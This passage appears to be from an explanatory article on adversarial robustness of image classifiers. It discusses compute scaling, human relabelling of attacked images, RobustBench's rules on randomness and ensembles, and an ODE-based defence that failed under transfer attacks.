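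The fit also implies that a network half the best size for a given loss can reach that loss with only about 10% more training computation, if it trains on enough extra images. The smaller network reduces the computation needed for each prediction, whereas an ensemble increases it.

The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations. The limit is partly due to the test itself. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and their results imply an average human accuracy of about 90% on the whole test set. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had erased the original object or turned it into something else. Excluding those images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

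### Noise and averaging on the leaderboard

No leading entry in *RobustBench* uses noise at test time, but the rules forbid it, so the rankings don't show whether noise would help. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) admit only classifiers that always give the same output for the same input. They accept that randomness can improve robustness, but object that it makes standard attacks much less effective, that EOT does not always fix this, and that robust accuracy means something different when the output varies between runs. They offered to relax the rule if a reliable standard test for such defences appears.

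The leaderboard allows averaging over fixed networks, and two of the top eight entries combine a pair. Both add an ordinary ResNet-152, which is accurate on clean images but undefended, to a robust WideResNet-70-16 in order to recover clean accuracy. They reach 95.19% and 95.23% clean accuracy, about two points above the best single WideResNet-70-16, but their robust accuracies of 69.71% and 68.06% are one to three points below it. Further down, a group of three ResNet-50s from 2020 has a robust accuracy of 51.56%.

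The list also includes a network related to the differential-equation view of residual networks. It adds a block to a WideResNet-70-16 that had 66.56% robust accuracy. The block follows a differential equation towards a stable resting point, so that small disturbances should die out. Robust accuracy appeared to rise to 71.28% under AutoAttack, but it fell to 64.20%, below that of the original network, when the evaluators also tried adversarial images made against the original network.
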